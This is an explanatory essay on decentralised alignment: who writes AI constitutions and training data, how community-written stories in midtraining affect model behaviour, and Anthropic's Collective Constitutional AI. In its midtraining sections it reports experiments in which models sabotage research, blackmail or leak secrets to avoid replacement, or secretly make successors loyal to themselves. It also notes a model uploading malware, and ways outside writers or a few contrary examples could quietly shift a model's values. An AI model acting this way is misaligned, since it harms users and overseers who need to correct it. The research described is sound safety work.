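# Decentralised alignment: letting many people write the values and training data of AI models

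## What is decentralised alignment, and why has it been proposed?

Decentralised alignment is the idea that many people and groups, not only the company that builds an AI model, should supply the material that teaches it how to behave. The models are large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, which produce text a word or part of a word at a time. Alignment means, roughly, getting such a model to behave as people want, but the term doesn't specify which people. In *The Empty Signifier Problem*, Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues (2023) likened it to a political slogan that everyone can support because it has no fixed content. They note that the vagueness ends once a developer writes guidelines and hires annotators, because somebody then has to decide which values matter and whose interpretation of them counts.

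Alignment data is any text, rule or judgement that developers use in training to shape how a model behaves, as opposed to what it knows. Developers use it at several stages, and proposals for decentralising it differ in which stages they would change.

### How a model gets its behaviour

Suppose a user has learned from doctors that their mother is dying. Nobody has told her, and the user asks an AI model whether they should. Families and medical traditions disagree about this, so the answer depends on values as well as facts. The answers below are invented to show the kind of change each stage of training makes.

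Pretraining is the first and largest stage, in which the model learns to predict the next word across a huge collection of text. Given the question about the mother, a model fresh from pretraining will continue as a web page might, with more of the same forum post, a stranger's curt reply, or a list of similar questions. The text it learned from contains many different attitudes to the question, and the model has no settled way of answering. Jordi Weinstock, a Harvard law lecturer, more harshly describes every such model as "born a psychopath" in Harvard Gazette's *One effort to safeguard humanity* (2026).

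Midtraining is a later, smaller stage of the same next-word training, using selected documents. It happens before anyone teaches the model to act as an assistant, so the model is still only completing text. If the developer picks many stories in which an AI system asks what a patient would want to know, the model becomes more likely to continue the question in that direction.

Fine-tuning is further training on a small, chosen set of examples, at this stage usually questions paired with good answers. After this training, the model replies to the user in a few considerate paragraphs, having learned both the advice and the manner of the examples. Sometimes it also learns a broader lesson. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) gives a similar example. If Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, trained it always to recommend professional help on emotional topics,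 even when that didn't help the person, Claude might learn that it is the kind of entity that puts protecting itself before helping the person.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a model using people's comparisons of its answers. The model produces two answers, one urging the user to tell their mother and one suggesting that they first find out how much she wants to know, and an annotator marks the better one. Developers use these records, called preference data, to train a separate scoring model to reproduce the annotators' judgements. In the usual formulation, the chance that an annotator prefers answer A to answer B is 1/(1 + e^−(a − b)), where a and b are the two scores. If three in four annotators choose A, its score ends up about 1.1 higher than B's. The developers then train the language model to give answers that score highly. Because A always scores higher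 than B, the finished model may give A, the majority's choice, almost every time rather than three times in four.

A constitution is a written statement of how a model should behave, used at several stages of its training. OpenAI calls its version a Model Spec. Carlsmith explains in *Video and transcript of talk on writing AI constitutions* (2026) that a constitution can serve as instructions to the model, but that its more important use is in creating and grading training data. Much of that work no longer needs a person. According to Anthropic's *Claude's new constitution* (2026), Claude uses the document to write practice conversations and suitable responses, and to rank possible answers, the annotator's job in the paragraph above. In the example of the dying mother, the relevant passages concern the user's right to decide things within their own life, their long-term wellbeing, and the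 interests of third parties. An answer that scored well against these passages would leave the decision to the user and raise what the mother might want.

### Who writes the material now

Claude's constitution, which Anthropic published in January 2026, was written mostly by Anthropic staff. Amanda Askell and Joe Carlsmith led the writing, and the title page also credits senior colleagues, "several Claude models" and many other contributors. Outsiders reviewed it, and the programmer Simon Willison (2026) counted fifteen names in the acknowledgements, two of them Catholic clergy. Weinstock and his Harvard colleague Jonathan Zittrain were also reviewers. Harvard Gazette reports Zittrain's remark that Anthropic has been open about this not being a constitution in the law-school sense of one "flowing from the governed".

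OpenAI revised its Model Spec on 29 October 2026. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), OpenAI writes the Spec, sets the boundaries and trains models to respect them; developers direct their applications within those boundaries, and users direct the model's work within the limits set by both. The blogger thezvi notes in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* that the Spec also remains the only source of root-level instructions, which developers and users cannot override. This is somewhat at odds with the company's stated view, in OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), that control of AI should not be concentrated among a few. OpenAI has changed the text in response to public consultation, but it chose which changes to make.

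Microsoft went further in asking for comment on its draft code of conduct. It released the draft on 14 September 2026, after consulting academics and business partners and holding focus groups with members of the public, and opened it to general feedback for six weeks. Help Net Security's *Microsoft sets security and safety rules for its AI models* (2026) reports that a revised version is due later in the year and will guide model development from 2027. Microsoft had not trained any of its current models on the draft. The draft's order of authority looks much like OpenAI's, with the code first, then the policies of the business operating the model, then the user.

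Paid annotators supply much of the rest, and how much it reflects their own values depends on their instructions. Kirk and colleagues separate two decisions: which traits to collect judgements about, and who defines those traits. For the chatbot LaMDA, Google's developers defined "safety" by objectives drawn from the company's AI principles and gave annotators detailed guidelines. Whoever wrote those guidelines had therefore settled most of the values in the data before the annotators produced it. By contrast, Anthropic researchers who hired people to provoke harmful answers let each worker judge what "harmful" meant.

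Annotators may not use their own judgement even when they are allowed to. *Decentralising LLM Alignment* (Peter and Devlin, 2025) draws on studies of annotation work, much of which companies outsource to marginalised groups. These workers face heavy workloads and strict quality checks, and they tend to give the answers they think the client expects, so hiring a more varied workforce changes the data less than one might hope.

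### Writing, deciding and tuning

Proposals to involve outsiders are easier to compare if we separate three jobs. The first is writing the material: stories, example answers, draft principles, and judgements about which of two replies is better. The second is deciding the rules, including what to leave out. The third is tuning the model, which means running the training and holding the resulting parameters.

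A developer can hand over any of these and keep the others. Annotators write but don't decide or tune. Volunteers who contribute stories for midtraining would be in the same position if the company chose which stories to use. Holders of a crypto token, a tradable digital coin recorded on a blockchain, could decide a rule by vote, which company staff would then draft and train into the model. Anthropic once gathered principles from about 1,000 Americans but decided itself which to use, and Peter and Devlin report that it adopted only one of them in its later models.

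Tuning can also be separate from the other jobs. A community can download an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone may run and retrain, and train a LoRA adapter for it, a small set of added parameters that changes the model's behaviour without retraining the whole model. The community then does the writing, deciding and tuning for the adapter, but it had no part in the model's pretraining or in any alignment the original developer had already applied. Calling a project "participatory" or "community-led" doesn't show which of these jobs the community did, so it helps to ask who had the power to say no in each project.

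### Two meanings of one term

In September 2025, Oriane Peter and Kate Devlin of King's College London argued for "decentralising alignment", by which they mean moving power over what models say from companies to the communities affected. They ask for context (stating whom a model serves and for what), pluralism (letting conflicting views stand instead of averaging them) and participation (giving those affected a real say in training and evaluation).

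In July 2026 Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company founded by OpenAI's former technology chief Mira Murati, used "Decentralized alignment" as a heading in *The Future Worth Building Is Human*, an essay about its mission. The essay describes many separately owned models that compete and disagree with one another, each with its owner's values trained into its parameters.

Peter and Devlin share Thinking Machines' objection to a handful of companies setting the values of AI for everyone, but they would give the power to different people. If a hospital tuned its own model to answer families like the one with the dying mother, Thinking Machines would call this decentralised alignment, because the hospital owns the model and has shaped it to its own purposes. Peter and Devlin would ask whether patients and relatives had any say in it. If they had none, the hospital has only replaced the AI company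 as the party in charge. Peter and Devlin also don't insist on many models. For a chatbot that advises voters, they recommend a single system with state-level oversight. Thinking Machines has a commercial interest in its version because it builds the tools customers use to tune models, and it openly acknowledges in the essay that it benefits when they do.

### The argument from power

Peter and Devlin start from the observation that alignment always has a target. They quote OpenAI's 2022 paper on RLHF, in which the researchers wrote that no one could align a system to everyone's preferences at once, and that they had aligned theirs to a specific group, made up of their labellers and themselves. Anthropic conceded in 2023 that developers play an "outsized role" in choosing their models' principles.

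They also argue that the alignment target is narrow. Models tend to reflect the outlook of Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic societies. The pretraining text already favours this outlook, and RLHF strengthens the bias by concentrating the model's answers on what the reference group preferred, an effect researchers call mode collapse.

The narrow view then spreads, because other companies build products on the same few models. These models produce text faster than any earlier medium, and readers increasingly cannot tell it from human writing. Peter and Devlin draw on Michel Foucault, who held that people with power can produce knowledge, which in turn makes their power look normal. They also draw on Sheila Jasanoff, a scholar of science and politics, for the point that power gathers around whoever controls the means of spreading knowledge, as it once did around the printing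 press. Only wealthy institutions can train a leading model, and alignment lets them decide which views it repeats and which it suppresses. The public comes to see the repeated views as ordinary, which makes those institutions stronger.

If that is right, adding more voices to the training data cannot be enough, because the company still chooses what to do with them. Inclusion that the powerful manage "does not – and cannot – dislodge this power", they write, so they call for control to be transferred.

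The argument is conceptual, and some of its steps are better supported than others. Few would dispute that alignment needs a target and that developers choose it, since developers have said so themselves. Research supports the claim that models skew Western, though the models studied are now several generations old. There is also some evidence that models spread their views to users, including a 2023 experiment by Maurice Jakesch and colleagues, cited by Peter and Devlin, in which writing with an opinionated model shifted people's own opinions. The claim that these changed opinions in turn strengthen the companies rests on theory. Supporting it would require evidence that the views models spread benefit their makers, and Peter and Devlin offer none.

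The argument also depends on developers having fairly tight control over their models. In a 2024 study described by the Harvard Gazette, the psychologist Mahzarin Banaji's laboratory asked models for career advice with only slight hints of the user's sex, such as opening with "hi!!" or "yo". The models steered women towards nursing and teaching and told them to ask for $9,000 less in salary. Probably no developer wanted this. Peter and Devlin attribute such harms to whom the models are aligned with, but much of the problem may come from pretraining text that alignment has failed to correct. In that case, alignment data written by new people could also fail to correct it.

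OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* gives a further reason to take the argument seriously. It explains that models now need to exercise judgement in situations their instructions do not address. The more often that happens, the more the outcome depends on values that somebody trained into the model beforehand.

### The case for one author

Consistency is the best argument for centralising the work. Carlsmith observes that without a constitution, different teams in a large company each shape part of a model's behaviour, whereas writing a single document forces someone to look at the whole and notice where commitments conflict. The argument is stronger if Askell and colleagues are right that narrow training has broad effects. A hundred contributors might each add a sensible rule, like the one about recommending professional help, and together produce a character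 that none of them intended.

A single author also gives outsiders a document to audit the model against and one organisation to hold responsible. Carlsmith argues that a published constitution lets the public tell which behaviour the company intended and which is a fault. In 2026 Anthropic reported that its model Mythos 5 had uploaded malware to a real software library after wrongly concluding that it was working on a simulated internet. The Harvard Gazette could describe this as arguably a breach of one of the constitution's "hard constraints" because the constitution listed them, and it was clear which company was responsible.

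These are real advantages, though the one about auditing is smaller than it looks, because publishing a constitution reveals the developer's intentions but not the training examples made from it. Claude's constitution also covers only Anthropic's mainline, general-access models. CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* reports OpenAI as saying that its current models do not yet fully reflect the October revision of its guidelines. People can assign blame only after the harm, which gives those affected no say beforehand. Central control is also dangerous because a single place where values are set becomes "a locus of power to be captured", as Thinking Machines puts it. A government or new owner that took it over could change the behaviour of every copy at once.

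Peter and Devlin concede that citizens might retreat into echo chambers if each political party ran its own voter-advice model, and that a central authority may have to settle disagreements that the participants cannot. They also accept that a community advocating violence should arguably get no platform for it, which means that someone outside the community must be able to refuse it one.

The argument for having a single author is strongest against letting many groups tune their own models, because no single body then sees all the results or is responsible for them. It is weaker against deciding rules by vote, as long as one developer still has to make the winning rules work together and take public responsibility for the model. It is weakest against having outsiders write the training material, provided a curator reads all the contributions together before they are used.

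## Can text written by volunteers change how a model behaves?

The simplest way for outsiders to supply alignment data is to write it. *Participatory alignment mid-training through community-written narratives*, a 2026 post on the online forum LessWrong, proposes that communities write stories in which an AI assistant behaves as they would want it to, and looks forward to "a million authors of alignment". Moderators would filter out harmful or useless submissions, and a developer would use the rest in midtraining, before the model learns to act as an assistant.

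The post's author thinks stories can hold more of what people value than preference data can. Someone who picks answer A over answer B tells the developer little about why. Interviews about principles reveal more, but researchers still have to reduce the replies to short rules, and participants often feel the rules miss what they meant. In the dying mother case, a volunteer could describe one particular family, what the assistant noticed about them, and why it asked a question before giving advice. Midtraining can use all of that detail because the model only has to predict the next word. The author also hopes to give people a say in open-weight models, which they can download but cannot influence much beyond small-scale fine-tuning.

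### What a model is supposed to learn from a story

To predict the next word in a passage about an AI assistant, a model has to estimate what such a character would do. If most of the passages in its training data show AI systems plotting against their makers, plotting becomes a likely continuation. Later training gives the model the role of an AI assistant, and the model bases its behaviour in that role on what it learned from those passages. *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard et al., 2026) calls these expectations the alignment prior, meaning the mix of good and bad behaviour a model would produce in a given role before anyone trains it for that role. Adding stories about decent AI assistants to the training data should make good behaviour a larger share of that mix.

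*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) provides some direct evidence for this account. The researchers gave Anthropic's model Claude Sonnet 4 a fictional scenario in which it could sabotage cancer research. The model misbehaved considerably more often when the scenario gave the AI a name other than Claude. The researchers think the model read the scenario as the opening of a dramatic story and, without the name it had learned to behave well under, reverted to what AI characters usually do in such stories.

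### Adding and removing text about AI

Tice and colleagues tested the idea by training models from scratch. Each model had 6.9 billion parameters, which is small by current standards, and trained on about 550 billion tokens (words or fragments of words), or roughly 440 billion English words. The baseline model trained on ordinary web text. For another model, the researchers removed nearly everything about AI, along with stories of sinister non-human minds, which together made up about 9% of the text. Two more models trained on the ordinary text plus about 1% machine-written documents in which AI systems faced a high-stakes choice. The AI systems behaved well in one model's documents and badly in the other's. The documents imitated forms such as news articles, research papers, lecture transcripts and science fiction.

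The test had 4,174 questions, each with a tempting bad option and a good one. In one question, the model is designing its successor and can make it faithful to the developers' specification or secretly loyal to the model's own values. The added documents covered the situations in 2,671 questions. The researchers drew the other 1,503 from a textbook and wrote no documents about them. The table shows how often each model chose the bad option.

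| What the model read | Situations the documents covered | Situations they did not cover | Covered situations, after later training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text | 45% | 40% | 34% |
| Text about AI removed | 31% | 22% | 28% |
| Documents about bad AI added | 51% | 40% | 21% |
| Documents about good AI added | 9% | 6% | 9% |

All four models went through the same later training, which was fine-tuning on about two million conversations and then training on preference data. The last column shows the results when each model was told that it was a helpful, honest and harmless assistant. Adding the good documents lowered scores on general ability tests by two to four percentage points.

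The fall from 45% to 9% is large, and the drop on the textbook questions shows that the model had not just memorised answers. But those questions share the same two-option format and broad subject. A LessWrong commenter on *Alignment Pretraining* guessed that much of the effect came from how closely the documents resembled the test.

The text-removal part of the experiment gives the most evidence about human writing, because people wrote most of what the filter took out. Most of them weren't thinking about training a model, but their writing about AI was apparently making this model behave worse.

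The model trained on documents about AI behaving badly was at first the worst of the four, but after later training it was better than the baseline. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make it easier for later training to target. But when they added these documents only during midtraining, the model still made bad choices 42% of the time after the same later training.

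### Can text carry a particular value?

Volunteers would presumably want a model to pick up the things they care about, as well as behave well in general. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) give the clearest evidence that this can happen. They took two copies of a small model, Llama 3.1-8B, and trained each on documents explaining a set of tastes in cheese, such as a preference for cream cheese over Brie. One copy's documents explained the tastes by a belief in affordable things, and the other's by a fondness for American culture. They then fine-tuned both copies on identical conversations expressing those tastes. Afterwards, the first copy preferred cheaper art, transport and fashion, while the second took more pro-American positions on economics and culture. Training on the documents alone had a weaker effect.

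Li and colleagues then put models in charge of a company's email, let them discover that they might be replaced, and gave them chances to prevent it by leaking secrets or endangering an employee. Midtraining used 41 million tokens of documents about a specification that explained why a model should not cling to its own existence. Together with fine-tuning on ordinary conversations, this cut harmful behaviour from 68% to 5% in one model and from 54% to 7% in another. Fine-tuning on examples with written-out reasoning, without midtraining, cut the rates to 48% and 14%. Far more of these examples, though, brought the second model's rate close to zero without midtraining.

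The researchers also compared documents that gave only rules with documents that explained the reasons for them. Given only the rules, one of the models twisted its own safety policies to justify harm in 20% of cases. Explaining the reasons reduced this to 2%, while adding more detailed rules of the same total length reduced it only to 12%. This is encouraging for the volunteer proposal, since stories are well suited to showing why somebody acts as they do.

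The effect of such text depends on how the developer trains the model afterwards. In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) invented a world in which AI clerks assign ships to trade routes, either by following a fair-minded charter or by choosing the cheapest crew. They trained a model of about 110 billion parameters on 190 million tokens of text about clerks who follow the charter, then fine-tuned it on 8,192 examples in which the charter and the cheapest price pointed to the same crew. When the two later pointed to different crews, the model followed the charter 90% of the time. When the researchers repeated the fine-tuning with 164 of the examples (2%) changed to favour the cheapest crew over the charter's choice, the figure fell to 13%. In conversation, this model still described and endorsed the charter about as readily as before.

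The same experiments tested rules that appeared in midtraining but never in fine-tuning. The model followed two such rules 53% of the time, compared with 19% for a model trained on unrelated text. For a smaller model, the figures were 37% and 26%. These gains shrank when the researchers replaced worked examples of the two rules with general descriptions. In a separate test on another model, they replaced fine-tuning with reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results without showing it example answers. Without written-out reasoning, the advantage from midtraining dropped from 34 percentage points to 8.

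Baines and colleagues ran most conditions only once and acknowledge that leading developers may have better methods, but their results suggest that volunteers' stories would mainly affect questions that fine-tuning leaves open. A developer could accept every story and then cancel the effect with a couple of hundred contrary examples, perhaps without noticing, because the model's statements would still suggest that the stories had worked.

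### A test on a larger model

In *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026), OpenAI tested the documents from Tice and colleagues on a model similar to its reasoning model o4-mini. One copy was trained on 230,000 documents about AI systems behaving well (about 340 million tokens), a second on the same number about AI systems behaving badly, and a third on neither. All three then went through fine-tuning and heavy reinforcement learning on mathematics, coding and reasoning problems. OpenAI left out its usual safety training, which could have masked the documents' effect.

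On the multiple-choice questions from the original study, the copies ranked in the expected order, with smaller gaps between them. That order did not hold on less similar tests. OpenAI ran seven sets of conversation tests, on topics such as deception, blackmail and compliance with its Model Spec. On five of them, the copy that had read about bad AI scored about the same as the copy that had read about good AI. The good documents worked better on blackmail, and the bad ones worked better on a test of concern for people's long-term well-being. On all seven, both copies did at least as well as the one that had read neither. When the models had to act on their own with tools, the three did not differ significantly on average.

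The documents about bad AI didn't do the harm we would expect if a model simply copied the characters it read about. OpenAI tentatively suggests that both sets of documents made the subject more salient. A model that has read about an AI system considering a betrayal has a clearer idea of what betrayal would be, whatever the character decided, so reinforcement learning can more easily steer the model away from it. The documents fit this explanation because they discuss why the AI rejected the alternative, so each set covers both options. Salience might also explain the odd result in the table, where early training on documents about bad AI led to a better model in the end.

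Both explanations can be partly right. Expectations about characters seem to matter most soon after midtraining and in situations similar to those in the text. After a lot of reinforcement learning, and in less similar situations, mere exposure to the subject may matter more.

What volunteers can achieve depends largely on which effect is stronger. If it is salience, a million stories would make a model more alert to the situations people wrote about, which is useful, but the model would not necessarily learn the writers' values. A bleak story about a care robot that manipulates its patient might help as much as a hopeful one about a robot that doesn't. In the cheese experiment, by contrast, the explanation in the documents determined which value the model learned, but Li and colleagues did not put those models through reinforcement learning of the kind OpenAI used.

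### Do stories work as well as other text?

Most of the documents in these experiments were closer to articles than to fiction. The largest collections of stories come from Aaron Silverbook, who runs the project Hyperstition AI. A hyperstition is a story that helps to make itself true. Silverbook began with 5,000 novels written by language models, described in *Meme-Magick v1*. They retell out-of-copyright plots with a kindly AI added. In one, based on *Huckleberry Finn*, Huck has a loyal AI companion. Readers of the blog Astral Codex Ten sent in about 200 plot ideas, but most had too little structure for the models to work from, so Silverbook provided outlines for the rest, taken from chatbots' summaries of popular fiction and an online collection of plots.

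A second collection contains 40,000 short stories of about 10,000 words each. They describe an invented race of benevolent beings, whose name is left as a placeholder. The plan was to train a model on the stories and then tell it that it is one of these beings, in the hope of avoiding the bad reputation of fictional robots. The settings range from ancient Egypt to the Great Depression, and each story illustrates three principles from Anthropic's constitution. The models had trouble with some principles. For example, a story about not being racist seemed to need a very racist villain, which they were reluctant to write.

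Tice and colleagues tried both collections in midtraining and got poor results, while the article-like documents worked far better. A model told that it was one of the benevolent beings chose fewer bad options than the baseline, but the researchers had also removed ordinary text about AI from its training, which by itself lowers the rate of bad choices. They suggest that one reason for the poor results is that long stories are mostly plot and scenery. In the LessWrong discussion, one of them estimated that the stories contained perhaps a twentieth as much direct description of good behaviour as the documents did. Small models may also struggle to generalise from a low-stakes adventure to a question about seizing power.

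Silverbook drew a similar conclusion in *Special Persona Training*, suspecting that the stories were too repetitive for people to enjoy but not repetitive enough to train a model well. Silverbook suggested next trying material closer to videos for toddlers, with a simple message repeated many times.

Anthropic's researchers had more success with fiction. Kutasov and colleagues trained a model on 14 million tokens of machine-written stories about AI characters who live by Claude's constitution, and misbehaviour fell significantly on tests that tempted the model to do wrong. The stories were not about blackmail or anything else in the tests. When the researchers later added about 12,000 stories (some 30 million tokens) to a larger set of documents, misbehaviour fell by a further factor of 1.3 to 3. The best mixture of stories and documents about the constitution cut the rate of blackmail from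 65% to 19%. The benefit of the constitution documents lasted through reinforcement learning meant to teach harmlessness, but that experiment did not isolate the effect of the stories.

These stories narrate what the AI character is thinking as it sets a boundary, deals with self-criticism or stays calm in a hard conversation. They average about 2,500 tokens, a fifth of the length of Silverbook's short stories, so a much larger share of each one can be about the character's conduct. Anthropic also used larger models and different tests. Kutasov and colleagues say they don't know whether the psychological detail matters or whether any stories about a kind AI would be enough.

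Conversations in which Claude advises a user who faces an ethical dilemma were more efficient training material than fiction. Three million tokens of them cut a model's rate of misbehaviour from 22% to about 1%. Without a final step in which Claude rewrote each reply to fit the constitution more closely, the rate fell only to 19%. Volunteers' unedited drafts might therefore achieve much less than their number would suggest.

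Variety across the whole collection matters too. Google DeepMind's *Synthetic document finetuning for instilling positive traits* (2026) reports that midtraining improved the model Gemini 3 Flash on most safety tests, but only after weeks of failed attempts. The researchers blamed some of the trouble on recurring plots, such as a character who criticises Gemini and then realises that it was right, and on passages that read like corporate propaganda. In a separate fine-tuning set, so many examples showed the model asking for clarification that it began to ask for it even when given 1+1. Each example was reasonable by itself, so a curator judging contributions one at a time would have approved them all. A large and mixed group of volunteers might avoid repeating the habits of a single language model, but people answering the same request can also write the same few plots.

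### Posting stories online or placing them in training

Volunteers could skip the developer and publish their stories on the web, where companies collect text for pretraining. Silverbook originally planned to do this. In *Flood the internet with stories about AI being nice*, Silverbook guessed that a training set of a trillion words contained about a billion words of fiction about AI, and that the AI misbehaved in 70% of it, leaving 300 million words about good AI. A language model could write a 100,000-word book for a few dollars, so 3,000 books, costing about $7,000, would double the amount of fiction about good AI.

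Silverbook's short stories would be a tiny share of the text used to train a large model. They come to about 500 million tokens. In a pretraining collection of 20 trillion tokens, a plausible size for a large modern model, that is 0.0025%, even if the developer's software found and kept every story. Tice and colleagues used about 1%, which is 400 times as much. Reaching that share would take 16 million stories of the same length. If text about AI makes up 9% of the collection, as the filter used by Tice and colleagues suggests, the stories would still be less than 0.03% of that text. None of these studies tested such small shares, and the effect might not shrink in proportion, but the results with 1% are no evidence that posting stories online would work.

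A developer can give the same stories far more weight by adding them in midtraining. Tice and colleagues used a midtraining run of 50 billion tokens, of which 500 million tokens of stories would be 1%. Adding text late in next-word training also helps. They found that models made bad choices 9% of the time after later training, whether they had seen 5.5 billion tokens of good documents spread over all of the next-word training or 500 million in its last 1%.

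This makes the amount of writing manageable. A million volunteers would need to write about 400 words each to produce 500 million tokens, and 12,000 people writing 2,000 words each could match Anthropic's larger set of stories. Getting a developer to agree to use the text is harder. Anyone can post on the web, but what they post there has almost no influence on a model. Their writing would have more influence in midtraining, but only if a company agreed to include it.

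### Writing for a cause

The most motivated people will probably write the most. Sentient Futures, a group concerned with animals and other possible non-human minds, for example, has run a writing competition with Compassion Aligned Machine Learning, a research organisation with similar aims. Visitors to a website enter an idea about animal welfare or the treatment of digital minds. A language model turns the idea into an essay or story in which AI systems protect non-humans, and the site automatically scores the result for compassion by the organisers' standards. The organisers offered $5,000 in prizes and plan to package the best pieces for AI companies to use in midtraining.

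Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026), in *Alignment midtraining for animals*, tested this kind of campaign for Compassion Aligned Machine Learning. They trained the small Llama model on roughly 2,700 machine-written documents favouring animal welfare, and it scored 77% on their 26-question test of compassion towards animals. A copy fine-tuned on questions and answers with a similar message scored 40%, but it had learned from far less text. Compassion towards people also rose, though the documents never mentioned humans. In a related experiment, documents that linked compassion to AI assistants worked better than documents that praised animal welfare in general. This would make sense if models learn what an assistant is like from descriptions of assistants.

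The effect did not last through fine-tuning on 5,000 unrelated examples, after which both copies scored about 52%. Brazilek and Tidmarsh warn that people could use the technique to instil undesirable values, and call for developers to disclose such interventions and involve several parties in choosing the values. A trade association or a political party could commission documents as easily as an animal charity can. Because a few thousand documents can change a small model, at least for a while, any developer that accepts outside text will need to know who organised the writing as well as who wrote it.

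### Could the training backfire?

In *Alignment pretraining could backfire* (2026), Variengien worries that a more capable model might recognise machine-written articles about admirable AI systems as fabricated. The articles describe events that never happened and that nothing else in the training data mentions, and language models are good at guessing where a text came from. Genuine sources would also show the model that its makers were worried about its behaviour. These facts fit a familiar story in which parents raise a child on a false picture of the world, and the child finds out and rebels. A model that applied this story to itself could become distrustful and deceptive, and because the attitude would come from early training, later training might not remove it. Variengien recommends training data that is honest about the world, and offers Claude's constitution as an example because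 it tries to shape the model's principles without changing its factual beliefs.

One commenter replied that there was no evidence for this, and that a model given good expectations early on seemed less likely to resent its training than one whose behaviour developers corrected only at the end. Developers could also tell the model that the stories were synthetic and what they were for. The commenter cited a 2025 study by Slocum and colleagues, which found that the stated reliability of a document's source made little difference to whether a model absorbed the document's content. Variengien answered that the study used about 20 million tokens, compared with 11 billion in the work by Tice and colleagues, and also found that implanted beliefs were fragile when they contradicted basic knowledge of the world.

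Another commenter doubted that a model would be especially suspicious of these documents, since developers use synthetic text for many purposes and no training set is a natural sample. They also wondered whether developers could give more weight to genuine documents instead, if enough suitable ones exist. Variengien conceded that the evidence for the worry was weak, but thought the possible harm was serious enough to justify more research as developers scale up the method.

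The objection is strongest against text that presents itself as fact. Some of the animal-welfare documents came from a template in which research had found AI systems to "naturally develop empathy for non-human entities" and an institution picked from a list had confirmed it. Openly labelled fiction doesn't claim to report facts. Stories by volunteers would be safer still, because real people would have written them to express their hopes, and a model that worked out where they came from would find no deception.

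OpenAI found that training a model on documents about bad AI sometimes improved its behaviour. The LessWrong proposal suggests this may be because strong models already discount synthetic stories. The finding doesn't quite support that explanation, because a model that ignored the documents should have behaved like a copy trained without them, but the model trained on them did better on some tests.

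### How to test human writing

Language models wrote almost all the text that researchers added in these experiments, including all the stories. The claim that human writing would work better because it is more varied and authentic is still a guess. Anthropic's results show that a fairly small amount of fiction can change a model, and nothing suggests that the fiction has to be machine-written. But the human writers in the proposal would not have a language model revising every draft against a constitution.

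A fair comparison would train several copies of one model on different stories, then give them all the same later training. The first copy would train on volunteers' stories, and the second on machine-written stories produced from the same requests. Both sets would have the same number of words and about as much direct description of what the AI does, because results from Silverbook's collections suggest that the amount of such description matters more than style. A third copy would train on machine rewrites of the volunteers' stories, to separate the value of people's ideas from the value of their prose. A fourth, the control, would train on human-written stories unrelated to AI, and a fifth on human-written stories about AI behaving badly. If the fifth copy improved as much as the first, salience would be the better explanation.

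The researchers would need to run each version several times, use tests that look nothing like the stories, and test again after reinforcement learning and after fine-tuning that includes a few contrary examples. Kutasov and colleagues' set of 12,000 stories is a reasonable size to aim for.

Even a clearly positive result for the volunteers' stories would show only that people can improve a model's behaviour in ways the researchers chose to measure. To test whether a model picks up a community's own values, two communities that disagree, for example about whether to tell a dying patient the truth, could each write stories to train a separate copy of the model. Researchers would then fine-tune both copies on the same neutral examples, as Li and colleagues did with examples about cheese, and check whether the copies gave the patient's family different advice.

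## What happens when members of the public write a model's rules?

Members of the public could state their values as rules, rather than write stories from which a model has to infer them, and several AI companies have invited them to do so. The fullest attempt so far is Collective Constitutional AI, an experiment that Anthropic ran in 2023 with the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit that looks for ways to give the public a say over technology. Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024) describe the process in *Collective Constitutional AI*, from polling ordinary Americans to training the model, which they believe was the first language model fine-tuned on principles collected from the public.

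### From 1,127 suggestions to 75 principles

PureSpectrum, a survey company, recruited 1,002 American adults who resembled the population in age, gender, income and region. It could not match them by race because its records did not include it. A web page invited them to help pick rules for "our AI chatbot" using Polis, an online tool for consulting large groups. Polis shows people one short statement at a time, and they agree, disagree or pass. After 30 votes, participants could add their own statements for others to vote on. They contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes, or about 38 votes per person.

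Staff from the two organisations made the other decisions, both before and after the vote.

| Step | What staff decided |
|---|---|
| Choosing participants | Admit only people who had recently read about generative AI and discussed it with friends or family, because pilot runs without this filter attracted spam |
| Starting the vote | Write 21 opening statements as examples, seven of them inspired by Anthropic's own constitution |
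| Moderating | Cut the list to 275 by removing duplicates, nonsense, offensive statements and requests that a constitution couldn't meet |
| Picking the winners | Rank statements by how far both of two opinion groups agreed with them, and stop at 95 separate ideas |
| Merging | Combine similar statements, so that an idea gained no weight from repetition |
| Rewording | Turn "AI should be respectful" into "Choose the response that is most respectful", the form the training method needs |
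| Training | Reuse Anthropic's existing set of harmful prompts, and leave the model to deal with conflicts between principles |

Staff tried to keep their own opinions out of the process. Two or three of them separately sorted and merged the statements, then discussed and settled their differences, and they changed the wording as little as they could. Some of their choices still mattered. Huang and colleagues thought the 21 opening statements probably made little difference, since only the first few voters were especially likely to see them. But at least nine appear almost word for word in the final constitution, so participants voted for some rules they didn't come up with, including rules against endorsing torture and against giving information without being confident of it.

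During moderation, staff rejected the statement "The AI should report illegal activity" because the model had no means of reporting anything. Companies now connect models to email and other tools, so whether a model should report a crime has become a practical question, and it would be useful to know what the public thinks.

The limit of 95 ideas also came from Anthropic's constitution. Staff worried that the training might fail on a text of very different length, so they counted the ideas in the company's version and took the same number from the public. This left out more than half of the public's 275 statements.

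Staff scored each statement by multiplying the shares of each opinion group that agreed with it, so a statement that either group disliked ranked low. This gives the smaller group some protection, but it leaves out whatever the groups disagree about. They split over a rule that an AI should put the common good before individual rights, and over the opposite rule, and neither made it into the constitution. When such questions come up, the model's answer will depend on the developer's other training. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) welcomes the experiment as a step towards more democratic alignment, but warns that it involves a kind of majority rule, in which the principles most participants chose would govern everyone.

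Participants disagreed little on most statements, and the typical gap between the shares agreeing and disagreeing was 75 percentage points. Huang and colleagues take this as a sign that public input could transcend partisan divides. That may be optimistic, because it is easy to agree that an AI should be fair, or that it should give the response with "the most good qualities", which is one of the 75 principles. Under the public constitution, the model in the case of the dying mother should choose the answer that is as truthful as possible, best promotes mental health, and most respects human autonomy. But the constitution doesn't specify whether the user's autonomy or the mother's is the one that counts. People who voted for all three principles could still disagree about what the model should tell the family.

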